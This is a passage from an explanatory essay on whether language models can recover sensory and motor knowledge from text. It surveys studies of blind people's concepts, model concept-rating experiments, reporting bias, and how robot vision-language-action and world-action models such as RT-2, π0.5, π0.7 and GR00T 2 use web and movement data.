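| Spiegel | Probably most of it, since she deals with a physical world | Not enough for coherent concepts or physical skill |
| Pezzulo and colleagues | Mostly, because touch and movement support her other concepts | Little, unless the model can also act and learn from the results |

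Chalmers discusses colour directly, but several of the other entries are inferences from each position's premises. He uses the thought experiment of Mary, who has learned every physical fact about colour in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees red, she gains a new experience and a new concept. But if she was already a perfect reasoner, this may not let her answer any new questions. That would explain how someone could lack part of a concept without it showing up in a written test.

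The colour case doesn't help much in choosing between the positions. The person lacks one kind of experience but can still touch a strawberry, taste it and ask a friend what colour it is, so even defenders of embodiment can expect her to use "red" sensibly. For the same reason, studies of blind people's knowledge of colour can show that some of it doesn't require sight, but not that a system could have that knowledge without any senses.

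The positions differ more about a model with a camera, and some of these differences can be tested. If Piantadosi and Hill are right that the model has already learned from text how concepts relate, it should need only a few labelled pictures to match many of its words to what the camera shows. Harnad would expect this to be much harder. He warned that people who want to connect sensors to a finished symbol system underestimate how hard it is to pick out the things its words refer to.

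Pictures may also be a poor substitute for taking part in a conversation. Bender and Koller mention Dutch children who liked watching German television but didn't learn German from it, even though it combined pictures with speech. Other studies they cite suggest that small children learn words best when an adult names what the child is already paying attention to. Yet they consider training on text with photos a promising direction, so they leave open how much interaction a machine would need.

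A computer stores a picture as numbers, and Chalmers points out that software could write those numbers out as text and give them to a text-only model. If that model processed them as well as a multimodal model does, it would be odd to say that only the multimodal model senses anything. He considers three answers: neither model has sensory concepts, both can have them, or only the multimodal model has them because pictures have a different function inside it. He tentatively favors the second. He also reports that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 got similar results on standardized tests such as law exams, which suggests that pictures added little to that kind of knowledge.

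Pezzulo and colleagues would say it matters what the camera is attached to. A model might learn to label fragile cups correctly from thousands of pictures taken by a camera on a shelf, but somebody else would have selected that data. If the camera were on a robot that could pick up the cups, the robot could learn how much force each one withstands and predict the result of its own grip. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that the two kinds of learning might lead to similar representations of some things, such as space, and they don't claim to know whether learning without action will eventually reach a limit.

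## Which parts of human knowledge can be recovered from text alone?

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind man might learn the sentence "marigolds are yellow" and still believe that "yellow" meant a texture. People born blind have to learn about colour from what others say, so they are the closest human equivalent to a text-only model. Psychologists have studied what blind people know about colour for more than forty years.

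### What blind people know about appearance

*The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms to a Blind Child* (Landau and Gleitman, 1984) describes the speech of three blind children from about 18 months to five years of age. Their speech was mildly delayed at first, then developed normally. Landau and Gleitman also tested whether one blind three-year-old understood words such as "look", and gave the same test to four sighted children wearing blindfolds.

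When told to look at something, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it. The blind girl kept her head still and explored the object with her hands. If told to touch a table but not look at it, she only tapped it. When told she could look, she ran her hands all over it. She also understood that other people look at things differently, because she hid an object from her mother by standing between her mother and the object.

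Landau and Gleitman searched 15 hours of video for clues that a blind girl could have used to learn words like "look" and "see". Her mother tended to use "look" when an object was within the girl's reach, but this was also true of most other verbs. The verbs were easier to tell apart by their grammar. The mother said things like "Let's see if Granny's home", but never "Let's put if Granny's home". A text-only model has no objects within reach, but it has a vast supply of these grammatical clues.

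*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) is a larger study in which 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The table gives the rank correlation between the two groups, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly about which pairs of animals were most alike. The last column measures how easily sighted people put each property into words, and is higher when they used fewer words and agreed on them.

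| Property | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest part of an animal's appearance to describe, which suggests that they don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that they mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. This leads them to say correctly that birds have feathers, but half of the blind participants also said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe.

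People can also infer colour when there is a reason for it. According to the National Eye Institute's (2021) summary of a later study from Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University, blind people understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects would have. Both groups said a book of fairy tales would have more colours than an instruction manual, and blind participants explained that colours grab a child's attention.

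Compared with the answers of a sighted reference group, other sighted people's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 and blind people's had one of 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 with each group. The model explained its answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen", although Hauptman and colleagues describe this version as trained only on text.

Blind people seem to share even some odd associations with colour. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

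### Why a blind person is not a text-only model

A blind person can hold a glass, feel its weight and hear it break. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes that people usually learn shape and size by sight but can learn them by touch instead. This may help explain the results with animals, since a blind person told that a snake is long and thin has handled other long, thin things. Blind people cannot perceive colour through touch or any other sense.

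The body also affects how blind people express what they know. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but no less often for objects they could handle. For a banana, people in both groups might begin by miming how to peel it. A text-only model may be able to describe the steps without ever having made the movement.

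The blind participants' mistakes are also hard to apply to a model. A person hears a limited number of remarks about hippos, while a large language model has processed far more text, probably including many statements that hippos have almost no hair.

### Comparing 4,442 concepts

Researchers can test language models directly by asking them to rate words as people have done. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, did this for about 4,442 concepts, including "flower" and "justice". They took the human ratings from two large surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people, which cover 18 dimensions in three groups:

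- Seven *non-sensorimotor* dimensions don't ask about a particular sense or movement. They include how pleasant, exciting or concrete a concept is.
- Six *sensory* dimensions measure how much people experience the concept through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.
- Five *motor* dimensions measure how much people experience it through actions of the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the mouth and throat, the torso, and the rest of the head.

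Researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human participants and ran each model four times. When the output included an objection that the model had no body, they changed the question to how much "human beings" experience each concept.

The models did very well on some dimensions. GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the average human ratings. But people also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

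| Model | Images in training, according to Xu and colleagues | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models never reached the human level on any sensory or motor dimension. The researchers found no sign that differences in how concrete the words are explained this.

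The researchers also compared how the models and people organize concepts. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are included. For each group of dimensions, they measured the distance between every pair of words and compared the models' distances with those of individual people. The two OpenAI models matched people slightly less well on the senses than on non-sensorimotor dimensions, and much less well on movement. Google's models were about equally poor on the senses and movement, so not every model showed a steady decline from the senses to movement.

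Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on movement. People may describe movements less often, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. More text could help with the first problem but not the second, and the ratings aren't enough to distinguish them.

### Do pictures fill the gap?

To estimate the effect of training on images, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each dimension is related to sight in the human ratings. The correlation with sight is 0.69 for how easy a word is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. The models trained on images had improved most on the dimensions closest to sight. This relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

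This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than pictures. The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so pictures may not have been necessary for GPT-4's results. It also isn't certain how much GPT-4 learned from images, since Hauptman and colleagues count their version as text-only.

Yang, Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025). The 30 models they tested included pairs made up of a text-only model and a version of it trained further on images. One test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, all in words, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn.

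In four such pairs, the version trained on images scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average. For three of the pairs, the gain on the visual questions alone was 1.7 to 4.5 points. Yang and colleagues think the gains are small because developers mostly train these models on still pictures with captions, which capture only the surface of a scene.

| | Visual questions | Hearing, touch, taste and smell |
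|---|---|---|
| People | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (text-only) | 54.6% | 85.8% |

The models, though trained on pictures, did worst on questions about sight. The hardest of these required them to fold, cut or turn a shape in imagination, or to work out the position of an elbow, while questions about colour were easier. Their main weakness was spatial reasoning, not knowledge of what things look like. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the human score comes from seven graduate students, so the exact gap between models and people matters less than which kinds of question were hardest.

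The two studies disagree less than they appear to. The models in each pair in the second study began with the same text model, so comparing them isolates the effect of images better than comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Developers added images to those text models after they were finished, whereas Xu and colleagues describe GPT-4 and Gemini as learning from images during pretraining. Learning from text and images together might work better, but neither study tests this.

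The results for touch, taste and smell also vary because the questions differ. A text-only model can answer whether pineapples are rough or coffee is bitter because people have written about both. They have written much less about how strongly they experience "flower" through the torso, which human raters can judge from experience. A model can therefore answer many factual questions about touch without matching people's judgments of how much touch matters to a concept.

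Both studies have to put everything they test into words. In *Language models and the ineffable*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott argues that if a tester can express both a question and its answer in words, a model could in principle have learned the answer from words. Such tests can show that a model lacks some knowledge, but they can hardly prove that no text could supply it. Yang and colleagues found some support for Trott's argument when they trained GPT-4o-Mini further on some of their own written questions. Its score on the rest rose from 58% to 79%, though it still did much worse than people on spatial questions.

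Trott uses faces as an example of something hard to put into words, because people recognize a face instantly but can rarely describe it well enough for a stranger to picture. The difficulty also depends on the language. English speakers agree less on words for smells than on words for what they see, but the Jahai, a group of hunter-gatherers, name smells as consistently as they name what they see. Some of what English text lacks can therefore be expressed in other languages.

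### Why text might make bananas green

People usually mention a colour when it is unexpected or useful to know. A shopper who wants yellow bananas writes "bananas" on the list, but one who wants them to last all week may write "green bananas". Researchers call this *reporting bias*. People leave out what the reader already knows, so how often they write about something differs from how often it happens.

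Suppose people come across 10,000 bananas, with these invented figures:

| Colour | Bananas | Chance that someone writes down the colour | Written mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Green | 800 | 20% | 160 |
| Brown | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Yellow makes up 90% of the bananas but only 31% of the mentions, while green makes up 55%. In general, the share of mentions that go to colour *c* is

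*w*(*c*) × *m*(*c*) / Σ *w* × *m*

where *w*(*c*) is the colour's share in the world, *m*(*c*) is the chance that someone mentions it, and the sum covers all the colours. A program that estimated *w* by counting phrases would conclude that most bananas are green. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the extra text would have the same bias.

Language models still identify bananas as yellow because they learn from more than pairs of adjectives and nouns. They also learn from children's books with questions about what colour a banana is, recipes that describe the skin turning from green to yellow, and descriptions of paint as banana yellow. Even if such sentences made up only one millionth of a 15-trillion-token collection, they would amount to 15 million tokens.

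People can know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but blind participants didn't use colour when sorting the foods into groups. A model could similarly answer a direct question about the colour of bananas correctly but ignore their colour when planning a fruit salad.

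Reporting bias is most serious for facts so obvious that nobody asks about them. Few people write that a plate is still in the cupboard after the door closes. *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023) tried to supply such knowledge by having an agent explore and complete tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated house, and training language models further on its experiences. The models improved by an average of 64% on 18 tasks, including tracking objects and planning housework. Language models can therefore learn some of what ordinary writing leaves out if something other than a human writer records it.

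### What instructions leave out

An instruction such as "hold the wet glass firmly" works because the reader already knows how to grip a wet glass. It identifies the skill without describing it. A robot needs to know how many newtons of force "firmly" means, and the writer has probably never measured that.

Even an exact number would suit only one particular glass. Similarly, a recipe may call for kneading dough until it is elastic, but it doesn't describe how the resistance changes under the hands, which is how an experienced baker knows when to stop.

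Timing is just as hard to convey. A glass that slips free falls about five centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the hand has to respond to the first small slip, before anyone could describe it. People also can't easily write instructions for adjustments they don't notice making. In Fortune, Hebert gives the example of someone who wakes with a sore knee and walks a little differently without thinking about it.

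All of this could be recorded as text. Sensors could measure the force on each fingertip a thousand times a second, and a language model could train on the resulting numbers. But a person or machine would first have to lift the glasses to produce that data.

### How much data reaches a child's eyes?

LeCun thinks the gap is enormous, and in 2024 he supported this with a calculation about a four-year-old child:

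- 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 58 million seconds
- 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second = 20 million bytes per second
- 58 million seconds × 20 million bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He compared this with a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child receives more than 50 times as much data in four years.

The result depends heavily on rough assumptions. LeCun later assumed one byte per fibre per second instead of ten, and a model trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. With these figures, the child receives about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes and the model 0.9 × 10¹⁴, which are nearly equal.

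A bigger problem is that bytes don't measure useful information. Uncompressed high-definition video takes up about 187 million bytes per second, but a streaming service can send a good copy with about 0.6 million, roughly 300 times less, because most of each frame is predictable from the one before. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes by LeCun's first set of figures, but learns almost nothing from them. LeCun's figures do account for some compression, because he counts the signal in the optic nerve, after the retina has condensed the input from more than 100 million light-sensitive cells in each eye.

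Text records what people thought was worth saying. The sentence "Wine glasses usually break on stone floors." is 43 bytes long, and the optic nerves carry that much data in about two millionths of a second. But a child would have to watch several glasses fall to learn the same thing. Comparing text with vision by number of bytes therefore greatly understates how much knowledge text contains, at least for facts that people bother to write down.

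The three blind children Landau and Gleitman studied received little or none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they learned to talk normally, and one of them understood a surprising amount about seeing. This suggests that the number of bytes reaching a child's eyes doesn't determine how much the child learns about the world. But the children had touch and hearing, so their success doesn't count against LeCun's wider view that intelligence needs experience beyond text.

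The repetition in visual data may also be useful. A child sees the same cup from hundreds of angles, and a learner that tries to predict the next view can predict it better by learning that the cup is a solid object. People rarely write hundreds of descriptions of one cup. LeCun's argument is more convincing as a claim about the kind of data that text lacks than about the amount.

### Fei-Fei Li's case for spatial models

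Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, argues that language models and world models learn different kinds of things. In an essay that Fortune quotes, she writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time". A world model should predict how light falls on a surface, how an object responds to a push, or what a garden looks like from an angle where nobody has put a camera. A written description of a garden might mention the roses by the gate, but it would rarely give enough positions and distances to work out which roses the gate hides from a given spot.

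The spatial errors that Yang and colleagues found fit Li's diagnosis, but they give less support to the idea that pictures alone would fix the problem, since further training on images helped those models only slightly. Li wants models to learn how a scene is arranged and how it changes, beyond matching pictures to captions. She has a commercial interest in the answer through World Labs, and the Fortune article includes no test results showing how well the approach works.

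Li herself doubts that programs that produce realistic scenes, which she calls renderers, can teach robots much, though they are the most commercially successful world models today. A renderer's video can show beautiful flames that no real fire could produce. Even a perfectly accurate video of someone washing a wine glass leaves out much of what a robot would need, because the camera records where the fingers are but not how hard they press.

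## What does language training add to a robot that also learns from movement data?

Most robot models now learn from recorded movements as well as from text and images. Developers can estimate what each kind of data contributes by leaving it out, or by keeping the movement data and changing the language model.

Google's SayCan (2022) kept the two kinds of knowledge in separate parts. A language model received an instruction such as "clean up the spill" and rated how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step. It worked only with words, so a second network used the camera image to estimate whether each skill would succeed in the current situation. The software then chose the skill with the highest score:

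score = usefulness × chance of success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model gives "pick up the rag" 0.6 and "go to the cupboard" 0.2. If the rag is in the cupboard, the second network might give picking up the rag a 0.1 chance of success and going to the cupboard a 0.9 chance. Multiplying the two numbers for each skill gives scores of 0.06 and 0.18, so the robot goes to the cupboard.

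According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, the language model's general knowledge improved such choices, for example by ruling out a placemat as a rag. But other software had to move the arm, which was the harder problem for many tasks. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that what the language model had learned from the web did not improve the movement skills in such systems.

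### RT-2, which wrote movements as numbers

Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model, RT-2, to do both jobs. They started with models that had already learned from text and images on the web, then trained them further on demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen. RT-2 learned to take a camera image and an instruction and output the next movement as a short string of whole numbers.

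The numbers specify how far to move and turn the gripper, how far to open it, and whether the task is finished. The researchers divided the range of each kind of movement into 256 steps. If the gripper could move up to 10 centimetres left or right (an invented range), each step would cover about 0.8 millimetres, and the number 141 would mean roughly one centimetre to the right. RT-2 predicts these numbers the same way it predicts words. The researchers kept mixing web material into this training, which worked better than using robot data alone, probably because it preserved what the model had learned before.

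Researchers compared RT-2 with several other systems in about 6,000 trials. One of these was RT-1, a much smaller Google model that learned from the same robot data. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks, but RT-2 succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. Some instructions, such as moving a can to the person with glasses, used ideas that were missing from the robot data. The best version of RT-2 succeeded on these more than three times as often as RT-1.

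Pretraining must have been important to the difference between RT-1 and RT-2, even though RT-1 had 35 million parameters and the largest RT-2 had 55 billion. A version of RT-2 with 5 billion parameters did very badly when it started with random weights. The pretraining included images as well as text, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Brohan and colleagues say that RT-2's physical skills were still limited to those in the robot data, so training on web data added no new movements. When asked for something to use as a hammer, RT-2 could pick up a rock, because it had learned about rocks and hammers from web data and how to pick things up from robot data. This training would not teach it to swing the rock.

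### From a camera image to a movement

RT-2 was the first *vision-language-action model*. *SACQ* (2026), a paper on compressing such models, divides them into four main parts. If someone tells a robot to put the wine glass by the sink, they work in this order:

1. The *vision encoder* turns the camera images into lists of numbers that represent what is in them.
2. The *projector* converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for words.
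3. The *language backbone*, which is a pretrained language model, processes the converted images together with the instruction.
4. The *action head* turns the result into one movement or a *chunk* of several.

The robot carries out the movement, its cameras take new pictures, and the process starts again.

RT-2 produced its actions one token at a time, which was slow. The largest version could issue only one to three commands per second, so a glass could slip from the gripper and hit the floor between commands. Many later models use *flow matching*, which produces a whole chunk of actions at once by starting with random numbers and gradually turning them into a movement.

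*π0.5* (2025), a report by the American start-up Physical Intelligence, gives the mathematics. During training, the software takes a real movement **a** from a demonstration and mixes it with random numbers **ω**:

**x** = τ**a** + (1 − τ)**ω**

Here τ ranges from 0, where the mixture is entirely random, to 1, where it is the real movement. The network receives the mixture, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference **ω** − **a**. If the real movement is 2 centimetres to the right and the random number is −1, the difference is −3. To produce a movement, the software starts at −1 and subtracts a fifth of the predicted difference five times. If every prediction is correct, the values are −1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.

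Besides being fast, flow matching can handle demonstrations that differ. Some people may have reached around a candle on the left and others on the right. A network trained to output the average would send the arm straight into the candle. With flow matching, different random numbers can lead to different complete movements, so the arm can go around one side or the other.

π0.5 uses both methods. Its developers found that training on tokens was faster but that flow matching was better for controlling a robot in real time. They therefore trained the model to predict movements as tokens first, and added a smaller flow-matching network later.

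*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that produces commands in chunks of 50. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands per second, so a full chunk would last one second, but the robot uses only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a newer chunk. If someone moves the wine glass, the robot can start to respond within about half a second.

### Models that also predict the picture

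A *world action model* usually starts with a network that generates video. The one in *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) receives a camera image and a written instruction, then generates both the future video and the robot's movements. To predict the video correctly, it has to learn how a napkin folds or where a pushed plate ends up. When the robot is working, the model can skip generating the video to save time, because the part that generates movements uses only the current image.

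NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues that a video model is a better starting point for a robot than a vision and language model. The video model learns what happens to a mug when a gripper closes on it, while the vision and language model learns to describe the mug. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it publishes the Cosmos 3 world model and sells the chips that run it.

The two designs overlap, since a world action model still takes instructions in words and a language backbone can also learn to predict. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) added a prediction task to the training of a policy built on Qwen3.5-2B, a vision and language model. The policy's success rate on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test of robot arms, rose from 77.0% to 81.1%.

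### What π0.5 lost without web data

Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on several kinds of data, including about 400 hours of robots doing chores in around 100 homes. It also used data from other robots and from the web. The web data consisted of captioned images, questions about images, and the locations of objects in them. The company then trained models that each left out one part of the data and tested them in mock homes the robots had never encountered.

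On four household chores, including putting dishes in a sink and making a bed, the model did not perform significantly worse when trained without web data, but it did when trained without data from other kinds of robot. The company ran each model only ten times per chore, though, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the web data.

In a second test, the robot had to pick up a particular object from a kitchen counter. The model without web data did significantly worse when the object's category was missing from the robot data. Web data also made a large difference when the model had to break a general instruction into steps, for example by deciding to pick up a cup next.

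These results fit the pattern in RT-2. Words and labelled images help a robot identify the object someone means and decide what to do with it, but they help much less with performing a familiar movement. If a guest asks for the gravy boat and no robot has ever handled one, the robot may rely on web data to find it and on practice with jugs to lift it.

The experiment probably understates what web data contributed. Even the version "without web data" was built on a model that had already learned from text and images, so the company removed only the additional web data. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of text alone, since all of the removed data involved images.

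### Does a better language model make a better robot?

If language ability is useful to a robot, a more capable model should make a better language backbone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested this in simulation. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested GPT-6 Astra.) They took nine vision and language models, added less than 1% of new parameters to each, and trained them all on the same robot data. The table shows four of them:

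| Model | Parameters | Calvin: average tasks completed, out of 5 | SimplerEnv: success | Libero: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

On Calvin, models that were better at answering questions about images also controlled the robot better, but the other two tests showed no such relationship. KosMos-2, the smallest model and one of the oldest, had the best result on SimplerEnv, and the largest model had the worst. Each SimplerEnv score comes from only 96 attempts, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but a large benefit from size should still have been visible.

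Pretraining was still essential. When Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on the robot data, performance collapsed on Calvin and SimplerEnv. The kind of pretraining may matter less than whether the model has any. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* reports that a policy built on the Wan video model succeeded about 97% of the time on the original LIBERO test, versus 71% or 84% for versions whose main network started with random weights. Wan learned to generate video from captions, so the useful pretraining was mostly visual.

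Zhang and colleagues also tried teaching the models about robots in words before teaching them to move. One dataset contained 667,000 questions and answers about real robot recordings, such as whether a grasp would succeed. Training on it greatly improved the models' answers to similar questions, but the resulting policies were no better at controlling a robot. Training on distances, sizes and pointing at objects had the same result.

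Zhang and colleagues froze one part of a model while the rest learned from robot data, to find out which part needed to change. Freezing the vision encoder of Qwen2.5VL-7B cut its SimplerEnv score from 46.8% to 25.5%. Freezing its word embeddings, the table that gives each token its initial list of numbers, made no clear difference. They conclude that vision is the bottleneck and that the language part is less critical.

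The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The word embeddings are only the language model's input layer, and its main network was trained in both cases. Freezing a part also preserves what it learned earlier, so if a frozen part works well, its earlier training may have been sufficient rather than unnecessary.

Their evidence about vision is stronger. In another experiment, they first trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict movements from real robot recordings, then built a policy on it with the vision encoder frozen. Without the first stage, the policy succeeded 27.6% of the time on SimplerEnv. It succeeded 28.0% of the time when the first stage changed only the language part, and 45.7% when it changed the vision encoder too. Learning to describe pictures apparently hadn't taught the encoder some details that matter for movement, perhaps the exact angle of a handle.

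*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports a similar pattern on real robots, where larger backbones did not always improve performance. Gemma 4 did well on more structured tasks, but PaliGemma2 was the only one of the three models that ever folded a shirt.

### Adding more movement

Experiments that add movement data and keep the rest of the training the same are rarer, and the best ones come from NVIDIA. The company gave two versions of its Cosmos 3 model the same training to control the same robot arm. Only one version had already learned from recordings of actions, including robot work, driving and camera movement. On RoboLab, a simulated test, that version succeeded 36.8% of the time and the other 28.1%. Some general models have since scored higher on the test.

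The stated difference between the two policies was the data they had learned from, yet NVIDIA calls this clear evidence that the improvement comes from the model's architecture. The result is better evidence that earlier experience of movement helps a robot, even when some of that experience comes from cars, but it doesn't measure the effect of language.

The amount of such data has grown quickly:

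| Data | Hours |
|---|---|
| DROID, the robot recordings used to train the Cosmos 3 policies | 350 |
| Mobile robots in homes, for π0.5 | about 400 |
| People working with a hand-held gripper, for GR00T 2 | 10,000 |
| People steering robots remotely, for GR00T 2 | 23,500 |
| Video from the viewpoint of people at work, for GR00T 2 | about 403,000 |

The DROID figure comes from the technical report *Cosmos 3* (2026). GR00T 2 is a world action model that NVIDIA presented in November 2026, and its figures come from Yi's article *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The three GR00T 2 collections add up to about 50 years of continuous recording, a tiny fraction of the 100,000 years in Goldberg's estimate of the data gap.

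More than 90% of those hours show people rather than robots. They contain no motor commands, but a world action model can still use them to learn what happens when hands move things. As NVIDIA added more human video, GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. Progress includes credit for finishing part of a task, so this doesn't mean the robot completed 70% of them. The tests were NVIDIA's own, and Yi notes that they are a long way from showing that the robot would work reliably in a factory for months.

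NVIDIA also tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. It succeeded 40% of the time without a demonstration, 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time. So little data can't have taught the robot to grasp or insert things from scratch. The demonstrations more likely showed which already learned movements each task needed, and where.

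Language-based planning helped with a different weakness. NVIDIA placed a general reasoning model above GR00T 2 to plan the work, check the results and deal with accidents such as a dropped part. In 100 attempts at each of three toy-building jobs, the combination succeeded 97 or 98 times, while GR00T 2 alone succeeded 71 to 84 times. The work is divided much as it was in SayCan, except that the planner can now check whether each step worked. If a robot clearing a table dropped a fork on the floor, the planner might detect this and send the arm back for it.

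### Did π0.7 invent a way to load an air fryer?

Physical Intelligence claims that π0.7 can combine skills it learned separately, much as a language model can write a recipe in the form of a legal contract. One example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no robot data. The robot failed with only the general instruction, but it could do the task when a person coached it step by step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

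The company then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions. With that model's instructions, π0.7 performed about as well as it had with the human coach. No one had to guide the arm through the new task, so words replaced a demonstration. However, the words supplied only the plan, and π0.7 still needed earlier data to learn how to grip a potato or pull a handle.

Whether it combined old skills in a new way depends on what was in those data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some material from DROID. The Decoder found that the DROID clip showed a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task as putting in a sweet potato.

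Physical Intelligence describes the air fryer episodes in its training data as "quite different" from what its own robot did. The robots differ, and one arm could not do the task by repeating another arm's recorded joint angles. But a model could have learned from those episodes that the drawer pulls out and that food goes in the basket, which is much of what is unfamiliar about an air fryer.

Ai and colleagues admit that their data are too large and varied for them to be sure which tasks are new. They argue that this hardly matters in practice, since "remixing" known behaviour is what they mean by generalization. That may be true for a customer who just wants a potato cooked, but the distinction matters for predicting what else the robot can do. If the robot needs a similar clip for each appliance, it will fail with any appliance that nobody has filmed.

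Physical Intelligence could settle the dispute by removing all the air fryer clips, training the model again and repeating the test, just as Li and colleagues removed every game with a certain opening and retrained Othello-GPT. In a similar but larger experiment, it removed the 20% of its robot data with the greatest variety of tasks, and π0.7 got much worse at short, unfamiliar tasks. Removing a random 20% did much less harm. So the ability to handle new tasks came at least partly from varied physical data, although this doesn't show how close the nearest training example has to be to the new task.

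The company's best evidence that π0.7 does more than recall its training data comes from a shirt-folding test. The company collected folding data on small, light arms, then tested the model on a pair of larger, heavier arms that had never folded anything. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who were also folding shirts with these arms for the first time. People using the small arms had often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better and could not have come from replaying the old movements.

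π0.7 matched several π\*0.6 models, each of which Physical Intelligence had improved by reinforcement learning for one job, such as making espresso or folding boxes. But its training data included recordings of π\*0.6 at work, so it partly learned these skills by copying the specialists. Some of its movements therefore still came from reinforcement learning, the reward-based method used in the earlier game-playing programs.

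### Generalist's claim for physical data

Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, has heard the suspicion that a robot's ability to generalize comes entirely from its language model, with movement as "this very thin layer" on top. He told Understanding Robots that his company's GEN-1.5 model, demonstrated in August 2026, was removing that worry. GEN-1.5 can learn a task from a single human demonstration. When someone asked it to put a block in a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, the robot took the paper off first without being told to.

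The demonstration doesn't show where this behaviour came from. Generalist combines language-model training with large amounts of physical data, and either could teach a robot that a covered bowl has to be uncovered. The next day, Robocurve, an independent testing group, found that Anthropic's general model Opus 5 could also get a block into a covered bowl, but it took seven minutes, while a specialized model needs about seven seconds. Physical data may therefore have contributed more to the speed than to the idea of uncovering the bowl. To support Florence's stronger claim, Generalist would have to retrain GEN-1.5 with the same physical data and a much weaker language model, and show that it still removed the paper.

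### What video of hands leaves out

In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks objected to teaching robot hands mainly with videos of people. Human hands contain thousands of touch sensors, and people rely on them constantly. With numb fingertips, even lighting a match becomes slow and clumsy. Video records none of what those sensors detect, so Brooks argued that more hours of it would not make a robot dexterous. He added that researchers had spent decades learning to record and process sound and images before neural networks succeeded with them, and had no comparable body of work on touch.

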